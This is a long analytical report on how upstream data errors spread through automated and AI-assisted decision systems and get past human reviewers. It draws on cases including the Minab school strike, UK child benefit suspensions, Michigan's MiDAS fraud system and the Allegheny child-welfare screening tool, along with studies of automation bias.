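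The share of bad outputs that begin upstream depends on the pipeline, so an organisation has to measure it in its own. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review research papers, analyses errors in its own multi-step pipeline. In one path, a later judging step had an error rate of 31.41% when the earlier output was clean and 47.45% when it was imperfect. Most entries were clean, however, so those with imperfect earlier output accounted for only 15.73% of the judging errors. Hard cases may also have caused trouble at both steps, in which case the gap between the two error rates overstates how much error passed from one step to the other. *DAComp* (2025), a test of AI systems that build data pipelines, found that calculation errors in later layers came increasingly from earlier ones. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) notes that one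 AI agent's output often becomes another's input, so errors can also pass between agents.

### Decisions that become training data

A model's decisions can damage later training data even when they are right. Suppose a model warns that a patient in intensive care is likely to die. The doctors change the treatment and the patient survives. The hospital's records now pair a dangerous set of test results with survival, and the next model trained on those records will treat such results as less dangerous than they are.

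In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this process with 130,000 intensive care admissions from New York and Boston. They trained a model on data from one period, changed the recorded outcome for some patients the model had correctly flagged, and retrained it on the altered data. Their 2022 preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, calls the changed outcome a label inversion. They set each model's threshold to identify 90% of the deaths, then measured specificity, the share of survivors the model correctly left unflagged.

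In the first simulation with the Boston data, only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death. After one retraining, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so the share of survivors who would trigger a false alarm rose from 56% to 73%. Across the simulated conditions in the published study, one retraining reduced specificity by 9% to 39% in relative terms.

Using one model also made another less accurate. Acute kidney injury often precedes death, so a model that helps doctors prevent kidney injury also changes the data used to train a later mortality model. Of 1,074 deaths in one training set, 404 were linked to kidney injury. If half of the correct kidney warnings worked, 185 of those deaths became survivals in the data, and the new mortality model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. When both models ran at the same time, treatment prompted by one could make the other's prediction outdated,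 which reduced effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

Vaid and colleagues tested two remedies, adding a marker to show that staff had acted on a prediction and removing patients whose predictions staff had acted on from the training data. Each recovered only some of the lost performance, and in the experiment with successive models neither made a noticeable difference when staff acted on many warnings. These results are simulated, and nobody knows in advance how often doctors will follow a real model or how often doing so will save a patient. They still give hospitals a good reason to record which predictions staff acted on, because no one can reconstruct this later from the outcomes.

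Other evidence favours retraining. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. It measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen admitted patient above a randomly chosen patient who went home. Over six simulated years, the average AUROC was 0.875 for a model left alone and 0.893 for one retrained every six months. The most likely explanation for the difference from Vaid's result is that the bed predictions did not influence who was admitted, so the outcomes stayed valid as labels. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study of 1.83 million records in which the performance of four models left alone declined gradually over two and a half years.

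Successful treatment removes evidence that a model was right, but feedback has the opposite effect in the benefits case, because a wrongly confirmed flag adds false evidence that the model was right. Sculley and colleagues add that two separate systems can influence each other through their effects on the world, as when two investment companies' trading models react to each other's bids. Similarly, a family whose benefit stops may fall behind on its rent and then be rated a higher risk by a landlord's screening model, even though the model's owner knows nothing about the benefits agency.

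People can also corrupt records or training data deliberately, and a planted error can follow any of these routes.

### Why a local fix can make the whole worse

Correcting a fault where it occurred is usually the right thing to do, but other parts of the system may have come to depend on the fault. A model learns how much weight to give each input in light of all the others, so changing one input can alter the importance of the rest. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement and summarise it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

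Correction layers can make the problem worse. Suppose analysts at the benefits agency notice that their model flags too many catering workers. They don't know that the tax office is slow to process notices from small catering firms, so they add a second model that lowers the original score for people in that trade. False flags fall. A year later the tax office clears its backlog, and the original score becomes accurate, but the second model still lowers it. Each organisation's change was sensible on its own, but together they cause the agency to miss real misreporting by catering workers.

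Sculley and colleagues warn that stacking several correction models can produce a deadlock, in which improving any single component makes the whole system worse. They recommend either building the correction into the original model, by adding inputs that distinguish the cases, or accepting the extra work of building a separate one.

Undeclared users of a model's output are harder to plan for because the model's owners don't know about them. For example, a housing department might find a benefits agency's fraud flag in a shared database and start using it to decide which tenants to investigate. If the agency then lowers the flag's threshold so that officials can look at more claims, the housing department will investigate more tenants, even though no one decided that it should. Access restrictions would at least force the department to ask for the data.

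Nushi and colleagues measured the effect of fixing individual components of the captioning system. They paid online workers to correct a component's output, ran the rest of the system on the corrected output, and had workers rate the new captions for 1,000 photographs. Before any corrections, 57.8% of the captions were satisfactory. This rose to 68.0% with a corrected detector, 59.3% with a corrected language model, 73.6% with a corrected reranker and 86.9% with all three corrected. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most, but correcting the reranker helped more.

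Some corrections made captions worse. When workers corrected only the activities in the detector's word list, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%. In a photo of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After the word list was corrected, the language model produced a caption about a person, because a teddy bear in glasses was an unlikely subject in the text it had learned from. The technology is now old, and the percentages do not apply to current captioning systems. The experiment is still useful because it changed one component at a time and measured the final output, which interviews with practitioners cannot do.

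Retraining the later model on the improved input seems a natural remedy, but it does not always work. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, show that a better upstream model can leave a downstream model worse off even after retraining. They divide the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts:

downstream error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

An upstream improvement can make a system's final output worse by increasing any of three kinds of error. Upstream error comes from information that the earlier model fails to pass on. For example, an image model may get better at telling cats from dogs by treating all dogs alike, which makes its output useless to a later model that has to tell breeds apart. Approximation error grows if the later model is too simple to use the improved output, and estimation error grows if it has too few examples to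 learn how to use it. Wu and colleagues also found such self-defeating improvements in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians. An organisation that corrects a data source therefore has to test the final decisions again as well as the source.

### When the model and the reviewer both fail

Sculley and colleagues mention one more way for an improvement to backfire. Combining several models often works well because they make different mistakes, so improving one of them can reduce the accuracy of the combination if its remaining mistakes more often coincide with those of the others. A model and a human reviewer are such a combination. For a wrong flag to become a wrong decision, the model has to be wrong and the reviewer has to miss it:

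P(both fail) = P(model wrong) × P(reviewer misses it, given that error)

The reviewer's average failure rate, perhaps taken from a training exercise, can replace the last term only if the reviewer is as likely to miss the model's actual errors as the errors in the exercise. A common-cause error breaks this assumption, because the fault that caused the model's error also makes the reviewer more likely to miss it.

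To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the benefits agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 have an out-of-date tax record. The model wrongly flags 800 of these. It also wrongly flags 980 of the other 98,000 claims, for reasons an official could discover from the file. Another 3,220 flags are correct, so officials review 5,000 flags in all. They catch 70% of the errors visible in the file but only 10% of those caused by out-of-date records, perhaps the ones where an official happens to phone the employer.

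| Cause of the wrong flag | Wrong flags | Catch rate | Corrected | Wrong decisions left | Left at a 70% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date record | 800 | 10% | 80 | 720 | 240 |
| Error visible in the file | 980 | 70% | 686 | 294 | 294 |
| Total | 1,780 | 43% | 766 | 1,014 | 534 |

Adding the two kinds of error as shares of all claims gives the same result: 0.008 × 0.9 + 0.0098 × 0.3 = 0.01014, or 1,014 wrong decisions per 100,000 claims. An agency that had tested its officials only on errors visible in the file would expect 534, just over half that number, even though its test was accurate for the errors it contained.

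Out-of-date records affect 2% of the claims in this example, but they cause 45% of the wrong flags and 71% of the wrong decisions left after review. The officials remove most of the errors they can see, so most of the remaining errors are hidden from them. An analyst who looked only at the officials' successful corrections would find 686 visible errors and 80 out-of-date records, and might well conclude that the tax data was a minor problem.

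Adding a second official who reads the same file helps less than it may seem. If the second official catches the same share of each kind of error that the first missed, 736 errors remain, of which 88 are visible errors and 648 are record errors. A single official who could check employment with the employer, and so caught 70% of both kinds, would leave 534. The figure of 736 is also optimistic, because it assumes that the second official has a fresh chance of catching each error, even when the file contains no sign of it.

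The remaining mistakes also enter the next model's training data. If the officials confirm all 3,220 correct flags and nobody appeals, the agency will record 4,234 cases of misreported income, of which 1,014 (24%) are false.

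## Three failures traced from source record to human approval

The officials at the invented benefits agency confirmed wrong flags because nothing in their files contradicted the tax record. Three real organisations also acted on wrong or incomplete records, but in each case someone had better information at the time. The first case ended in a missile strike on a school. In the other two, families and unemployed workers lost money.

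### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once belonged to the base.

Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. In April the local prosecutor gave a total of 156, including 120 pupils. Airwars (2026), a London-based group that tracks civilian harm, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children.

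The Pentagon has investigated the strike, but no release of its findings had come to light by early December. Members of Congress say that in April the investigating officer submitted a first version to Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited sources who did not expect a release before the elections.

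Official statements reveal little about what happened inside the military. Most of the detail comes from anonymous officials, though satellite images independently confirm that the site had changed. The Pentagon says that the investigation continues, and the White House says that the United States does not target civilians. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible", but doubted that anyone could ever say what had happened. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

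#### An old classification and an unconnected note

The source record classified the site as military, which had once been correct. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that the school building and the base shared a compound in images from 2013, but that by 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) nevertheless sent Centcom a code labelling the building a military target, and that Centcom's officers created the strike coordinates from the agency's data.

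At least one analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but that the people who develop targets did not know this (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026). A U.S. Senate letter (2026) signed by 25 senators cites reports that staff reviewed the site several more times in later years without updating the database.

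That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Every site in it has an agency responsible for keeping the entry current, but a person familiar with the process could tell The Washington Post only that the responsible agency was probably either Centcom's intelligence staff or the DIA (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026). Gopinath and colleagues heard of similar gaps in ownership at companies.

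#### From the database to the approval

Military staff loaded the site, with its old classification, into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets. Maven is planning software made by Palantir, an American data-analysis company, and combines more than 150 data inputs. During the planning for Iran, it suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Minab site was among the targets recommended for the first day, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times.

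Maven probably did not discover the site. A former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the facility had not already been on a target list, because the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. Maven also used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, but accounts of Claude's part differ. The Decoder says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

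Under the usual procedure, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then review a proposed target. A three-star commander or someone more senior normally approves it, though the Post could not establish who approved this one. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said publicly in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and nothing in the later reporting contradicts him.

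Those people were looking at a site that the military had classified as a target for years. The New Indian Express, in an explainer on Bloomberg's findings, reports that confidence in the classification stayed high from one stage of review to the next. A reviewer who accepts the classification and checks only whether the strike is lawful and useful will not find this error. Like the second benefits official, further reviewers who do the same add little protection.

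The reviewers could have found independent evidence. When the DIA's data is old, officers are supposed to verify it with satellite images or other data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Centcom's officers are also responsible for checking what they receive. People briefed on the investigation told The New York Times in March that it was not yet clear why Centcom had used outdated information or who had failed to verify it.

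#### The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed

The commanders may also have been warned. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's targeting systems marked some Iranian records as out of date and in need of review, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. According to Straight Arrow News' summary of the report, *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, three people described the bypassed warnings, and two of them said that commanders went ahead for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report.

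According to the same CNN report, relayed in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), much of the intelligence on the war's first targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had started with mobile and more threatening sites and had not reached every fixed site when the strikes began. Looking first for missile launchers that may have moved is reasonable, but a change in a building's use matters just as much for a strike.

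The 2019 note recorded what had changed, but it was in a system that the people building the target list did not use. The age warnings were in the right system, but they showed only that a record was old, so a commander faced with many old records could not tell which of them were wrong. That uncertainty was a reason to order a new look at the site or to leave it off the first day's list. A firm age limit on target data would have forced that choice.

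The pace made new checks harder. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and with Maven, staff prepared target lists in minutes instead of hours. Checking whether a building is still a naval facility does not speed up in the same way, because someone has to obtain and interpret recent evidence.

Still, pace alone is a weak explanation. Suppose comparing old and new images of a site takes half an hour. A thousand sites would then take 500 hours, or five hours each for 100 analysts. The half-hour is a guess and difficult sites would take longer, but The New York Times reports that the intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's regional commands. The senators also point out in their letter that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

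Several other safeguards were missing or weak. It is unclear whether Centcom used an optional procedure for vetting the intelligence behind a target. Its team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and officials told Bloomberg that no member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory. The Pentagon keeps a list of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date and that cuts had stopped his office from updating it.

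#### The dispute over AI's part

In March, the first detailed accounts played down the role of AI. In the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They blamed the people who compile target lists for missing changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or failing to enter it in the database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. Officials also told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

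This kind of failure predates modern AI. In 1999 American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA used old maps and wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

By September, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation were instead emphasizing to Bloomberg that some people at Centcom had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

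These accounts can be reconciled, because Semafor's sources explained where the wrong classification came from and Bloomberg's explained why nobody corrected it. People can enter a bad record and leave it uncorrected, the software can process it as designed, and the software's users can still check less carefully because they believe it checks for them. Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight on why nobody corrected the classification, since they knew the investigation from the inside and spoke after its main work was done. But they were anonymous, and the report that could confirm their account remains unpublished.

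Santoro (2026) argues in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* that a person consulting the same database would have reached the same conclusion. That is probably true of someone who consulted only the database. But a targeting officer who knew that Maven did not check the age of its inputs might have asked for a new image. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the software did the most damage by leading its users to think they could skip steps.

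#### Discovery and repair

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The first two stages of the standard damage assessment, completed within a week, also pointed to an American strike. Cohen's July CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported that the military had still not ordered the third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace that stage. CNN's sources also said that Centcom had restricted access to the investigators' interviews, which could have helped commanders still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes.

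The only specific technical fix in the public accounts is a function that Palantir added to Maven after the strike. It reviews the underlying intelligence again and looks for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, but gave no numbers. It could have caught the Minab error by comparing the old database entry with recent images, the 2019 note or public information about the school, but only if it had access to at least one of them.

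The DIA, which oversees both the old database and its replacement, did not directly address their flaws when Bloomberg asked. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine asks what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what must happen to the target afterwards (Kaine, 2026). Those procedures matter at least as much as the software, because an analyst who notices a mistake needs a way to correct the record that everyone else uses.

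### British child benefit and the missing return journeys

In 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), stopped child benefit for thousands of parents because travel records suggested they had left the country. Parents who go abroad can normally keep the benefit for only eight weeks, so HMRC matched its list of claimants against the Home Office's international travel records to find people who had left and not returned. The matching used no learned model or risk score.

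The government had announced a wider operation that August, after a pilot in which 15 investigators stopped payments to about 2,600 people. HMRC then suspended benefit payments to about 23,500 families. In October the Guardian and The Detail, a news site in Belfast, reported that many of these families had never moved abroad.

The travel records were incomplete. A family from Northern Ireland might fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and drive home across a border with no routine passport checks, leaving the Home Office with a record of the departure but not the return. Other parents had booked a flight and never boarded it. HMRC took a missing return record to mean that the family was still abroad, which is the same mistake as reading a failed join as a true zero.

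An employee who looked only at the result of the match would have seen a departure, no return and a benefit still being paid, just as they would for someone who had emigrated. HMRC already had better evidence, because employers regularly report wages to it through the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, and a parent with a current British payslip has probably not emigrated. HMRC told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that it had checked PAYE records in its pilot but dropped the check when it expanded the operation.

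Parents knew best whether they still lived in the UK, but HMRC stopped their payments before asking them. Its letters then gave them a month to prove that they still lived there. The errors became public because parents complained to journalists and politicians. HMRC apologised, began reviewing the cases, restored the PAYE check and said it would give parents a month to reply before suspending a payment.

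The second change is probably more important, because anyone who receives the letter can answer it, whereas a PAYE check cannot clear a parent who is self-employed or has no job. Some of the 23,500 suspensions were correct because the family had left. For the same reason, the pilot's 2,600 stopped payments show how much action the investigators took, and would show accuracy only if someone had checked where those families lived.

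### MiDAS and unemployment fraud in Michigan

Unlike the other two cases, an older American one provides error rates for decisions made with and without people. In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), partly to detect fraudulent claims. Until August 2015 the system could find someone guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case.

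One major fault was how the system used wages. Employers reported a worker's pay by quarter, while claimants reported their income by week. Claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit against contractors and agency officials, said MiDAS spread quarterly pay evenly over the weeks. Suppose a worker earned $1,000 a week for six weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. The employer would correctly report $6,000. MiDAS would divide that by 13 to get about $460 a week, so the worker would appear to have hidden income in the seven weeks without wages.

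Both source records in this example are accurate. The error came from the calculation of weekly averages, and an employee who saw only those averages would have had the same false evidence the system used. The employer's payroll records would have revealed the error because they showed which weeks the person had worked.

MiDAS sent claimants questionnaires asking for an explanation, but many never saw them because they went to online accounts that people had often stopped checking once their benefits ended. If a claimant did not answer within ten days, the system could treat the silence as grounds for a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

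The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from this period. Of 40,195 findings the system made alone, 85% (about 34,200) were wrong. Of 22,589 findings with some human involvement, 44% (about 9,900) were wrong. The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automated findings.

The rate with human involvement was about half the fully automated rate, which suggests that the employees helped somewhat. However, the agency did not assign cases at random. Employees may have handled different kinds of case, perhaps ones in which the claimant had replied, and this could explain part of the gap. The phrase "some human involvement" also leaves unclear how much employees reviewed and whether they had anything besides the system's own figures.

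The two percentages also don't give a catch rate, because they cover only the fraud findings that the agency issued and leave out any wrong flags that employees rejected beforehand. If employees had rejected 10,000 wrong flags and let 9,900 through, they would have caught about half. If they had rejected only 1,000, they would have caught about 9%. In both cases, 44% of the issued findings would be wrong. The review does establish that a person's involvement did not ensure that a finding was right, since more than four in ten of those findings were wrong.

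Claimants and their lawyers exposed the problem through appeals and a federal lawsuit filed in 2015. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that year and later refunded about $21 million. The state agreed to a further $20 million settlement in 2022. This money reached some people years after the agency had taken their wages or tax refunds, and it could not undo the evictions and bankruptcies that some of them blamed on the accusations.

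### Where the correct information was

| Case | Fault in the data | Who had better information | Could the approver reach it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab | Site still classified as military | The analyst who wrote the 2019 note; anyone with recent satellite images | The note, apparently not; new images, probably, if someone had asked for them |
| Child benefit | Departures with no matching return | HMRC's payroll records; the parents | Yes, by checking PAYE or writing to parents before stopping payments |
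| MiDAS | Quarterly wages averaged over weeks | Employers' payroll records; the claimants | Usually there was no approver; an employee could have asked the employer |

The child benefit case is the clearest, because HMRC already held the payroll data and had used it in the pilot. Michigan's agency would have needed time to contact employers, but a fraud finding about past benefits could wait a few weeks without much harm. Both organisations could also have got an answer from the person affected before taking any money, if they had used a channel that person read and had not treated a lack of reply as an admission.

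Minab is harder to judge. If the reporting is right, the approvers could not have found the analyst's note by searching the target database, however carefully. They could have acted on the age warnings, but that would have made the first day of strikes slower or smaller. Centcom could not realistically have asked the school whether it was a naval facility, so catching the error depended on someone looking at a recent image.

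## Whether reviewers catch errors that began upstream

The Minab strike, the child benefit suspensions and the MiDAS accusations became public because nobody stopped an error in time. When a reviewer corrects an error, it usually goes unreported, so a collection of failures cannot show how often review works. To measure that, researchers need a system in which some outputs were wrong, reviewers didn't know which, and the correct outputs can be calculated later. A child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania met these conditions by accident.

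### Wrong zeros at a child-welfare hotline

Call screeners at Allegheny County's hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect decide whether to screen in a report, so that a social worker investigates, or to screen it out. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses records of a family's earlier contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health services. One model estimates how likely the county is to remove a child from home, and another estimates how likely someone is to call about the same child again. The tool converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the screener the highest score for any child in the report. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the report also gets a "mandatory screen-in" label, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

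The tool's live database queries wrongly returned zeros for some inputs. The model could therefore score a family that the county had investigated several times as if the family had no history, much as the failed join made active music subscribers look inactive. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the scores the tool would have produced from correct inputs. The study covered 11,802 reports up to December 2017, excluding those the county had to investigate by law.

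Allegheny's screeners treated a mistaken score differently from a correct score of the same value, so they were not simply following the tool. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. They screened in 66% of all reports with the mandatory label, but 57% of those labeled by mistake. When a report should have had the label but showed a removal score more than 12 points too low, they were as likely to screen it in as a report that had the label.

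Later visits suggest that many of these decisions were sound. In the 11–15 band, the county offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

None of these percentages measures how often screeners catch errors. A screener can have good reasons to investigate a family with a low score, because the score doesn't account for what the caller has just described. The recalculated score is what the tool should have displayed, which may differ from the real danger to the child. The county later dropped the model that predicted further calls. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), its human services department explains that a high score on that model could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

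Many of the errors were also small. Most displayed scores matched the correct ones or came close, and an error of one or two points would rarely change a decision.

The screeners also had unusually good evidence. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, which still held the right figures. The fault lay between the records and the model, so screeners could avoid it by checking the records. If a record had itself been wrong, like the tax office's entry for the woman from the bakery, the screener would have seen the same error that went into the model. Because this fault replaced true figures with zeros, it tended to hide a family's history, which is fairly easy to notice for anyone who opens the file.

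### Scores that were too low and scores that were too high

The same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, reanalyzed the data in a 2022 paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, accounting for the month, the individual screener and the type of allegation. Among reports with the same correct score, they found that the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was right.

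That looks odd, since a misleadingly low score should if anything have discouraged investigation. It probably happened because the fault did not affect scores at random. The researchers could partly predict the size of the error in a report's score from the report's details, and the families with scores that were too low seem to have been at greater risk. Once the county investigated them, the odds that it would offer services or reopen an old case were nearly three times as high. The screeners noticed risk that the displayed score did not capture, but the size of the effect is partly due to which families had faulty scores.

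The reanalysis was less reassuring about wrong mandatory labels. Screeners appeared more likely to investigate a report with a wrong label than a similar report without one, and those investigations appeared less likely to lead to services. Fogliato and colleagues take this as a hint of automation bias. Only 41 reports had a wrong label, so each decision moves the investigation rate by more than two percentage points, and the data cannot confirm or rule out that bias.

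This is consistent with the 57% in the first study. That figure was low compared with the rate for labelled reports in general, whereas the reanalysis compared wrongly labelled reports with similar unlabelled ones. A wrong label could well push a screener towards an investigation and still have less effect than a correct label on a more serious case.

Experience made little difference to how screeners responded to scores that were too low. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) examined 14,475 reports from a period when 76 people worked as screeners, including senior staff who had done the job before the tool existed. When the displayed score was too low, screeners were 27 percentage points more likely to investigate than when a correct score had the same value. The gap shrank to 12 points after the researchers adjusted for the supervisor,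 the month and the details of the report. For reports without the mandatory label, the adjusted gap was 14 points for senior staff, 15 for newer staff and 14 for temporary staff.

Scores that were too high had a much smaller effect, lowering the chance of an investigation by about four points. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that such errors are harder to spot, and that staff may worry more about missing a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts that found the opposite asymmetry. Clerical mistakes had produced wrong sentencing recommendations, and judges tended to follow mistakenly short sentences for violent offences but discounted mistakenly long ones. Reviewers may be better at catching errors that push against their own inclination. An organisation that has tested its staff on errors in one direction therefore knows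 little about how they handle errors in the other.

The fault also made the screeners look more biased than they were. Displayed scores were too high more often for white children than for Black children. When Cheng and Chouldechova compared reports with the same displayed score, screeners were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate those involving Black children. The difference was 0.2 percentage points after the researchers accounted for the type of scoring error. An auditor who trusted the displayed scores could have blamed the screeners for a disparity that began in a database query.

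### Ignoring a score and correcting it

Administrative data cannot show whether a screener noticed that a score was wrong or just paid little attention to it. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, came closer to distinguishing the two by analysing transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. As part of a randomised trial, some teams could look up a score from a similar tool after their first discussion.

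A high score changed only two decisions. In one, a team was about to screen out an allegation of physical abuse when it saw a score of 16 and looked again at unexplained cuts on the child. More often, caseworkers dismissed the scores they disagreed with, saying that the tool gave too much weight to old events or did not account for the current allegation. One caseworker guessed that a score would be 8, learned that it was 15 and decided to "stick with 8". Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the scores and the teams' decisions.

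The caseworkers' criticisms were partly right, since the tool did leave out the current report. But the researchers never saw anyone question a score that matched the team's own view. Accepting a matching score is harmless when the score and the team's view were formed independently, but it is a serious weakness when a common-cause error has affected both, because the match then looks like confirmation.

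Nobody had identified any of the Douglas County scores as faulty, so the transcripts do not show whether the teams could catch upstream errors. They do suggest that the Allegheny screeners may have resisted wrong scores without detecting them, because they gave the score little weight. That can't fully explain the Allegheny results, though, because after the launch screeners investigated 71% of the reports that merited the mandatory label, up from 58% before.

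*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) found a similar resistance among admissions officers at a selective American university. In an experiment with 19,545 applications, the researchers built two models of about equal accuracy that gave different scores to 73% of applicants, then randomly chose which score the officers saw. When officers saw the higher score, the chance of admission was 0.42 percentage points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

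The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and no applicant advanced or failed on the score alone. The result does not rule out an increase of about one point, which would matter at a university that admitted only 5.4% of applicants. The experiment shows that the officers did not simply follow whichever number they were given, but it did not test whether they would catch a wrong score, because neither model was known to be at fault.

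Staff can also benefit from a score without following it. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 at another American child-protection agency. Teams of about five social workers could consult a risk score for only some families, and had full discretion over whom to investigate. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children whose scores the teams could see, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same.

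The score covered a family's past, and the workers also knew the current allegation. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score led them to consider what had changed. This is good evidence that an accurate score and a well-informed team can work better together, but the trial did not test what happens when the score is wrong.

### Experiments in which reviewers missed errors

Doctors with plenty of evidence did much worse than the Allegheny screeners. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, asked 457 clinicians in 13 American states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. The cases included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician saw two cases without AI, six with a model's predictions and one with advice from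 an imaginary colleague.

Without AI, the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 73%. A standard model that explained its predictions raised this by 4.4 percentage points. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%. The researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to see explanations of the model's predictions, but the explanations did not restore the lost accuracy. Jabbour told Michigan Medicine that much work remained before such tools could explain a model's decisions in a way clinicians understand.

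This study is a much better match for automation bias than the invented benefits case, because the clinicians had evidence that could have contradicted the model. But it was a survey with imaginary patients. A doctor on a ward can order another test or check the patient again in an hour, and has more to lose by being wrong.

Sele and Chugunova ran an online experiment with 292 participants, some of whom could adjust a recommendation before it took effect. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, these participants were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. An organisation cannot assume that reviewers who miss small errors will still stop the worst ones.

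Experts who assessed teaching videos showed the more reassuring pattern. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts in Taiwan scored 12 videos on ten qualities, each from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, and rated how much they agreed with them. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and they analyzed 26 of these errors.

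The experts caught 44% of these errors, meaning they clearly disagreed with the score, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Even when the error was as large as the scale allowed, experts who had watched the video failed to object almost half the time. They also had more warning than most reviewers get, because the instructions told them to verify the scores and not copy them.

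Few of the planted errors ended up in the experts' final assessments, so missed errors did less harm here than one would expect from the catch rate. The experts had recorded their own scores before seeing the AI's. Where the researchers had planted an error, the experts changed only 21% of their scores, and 17% of those changes were towards the planted score.

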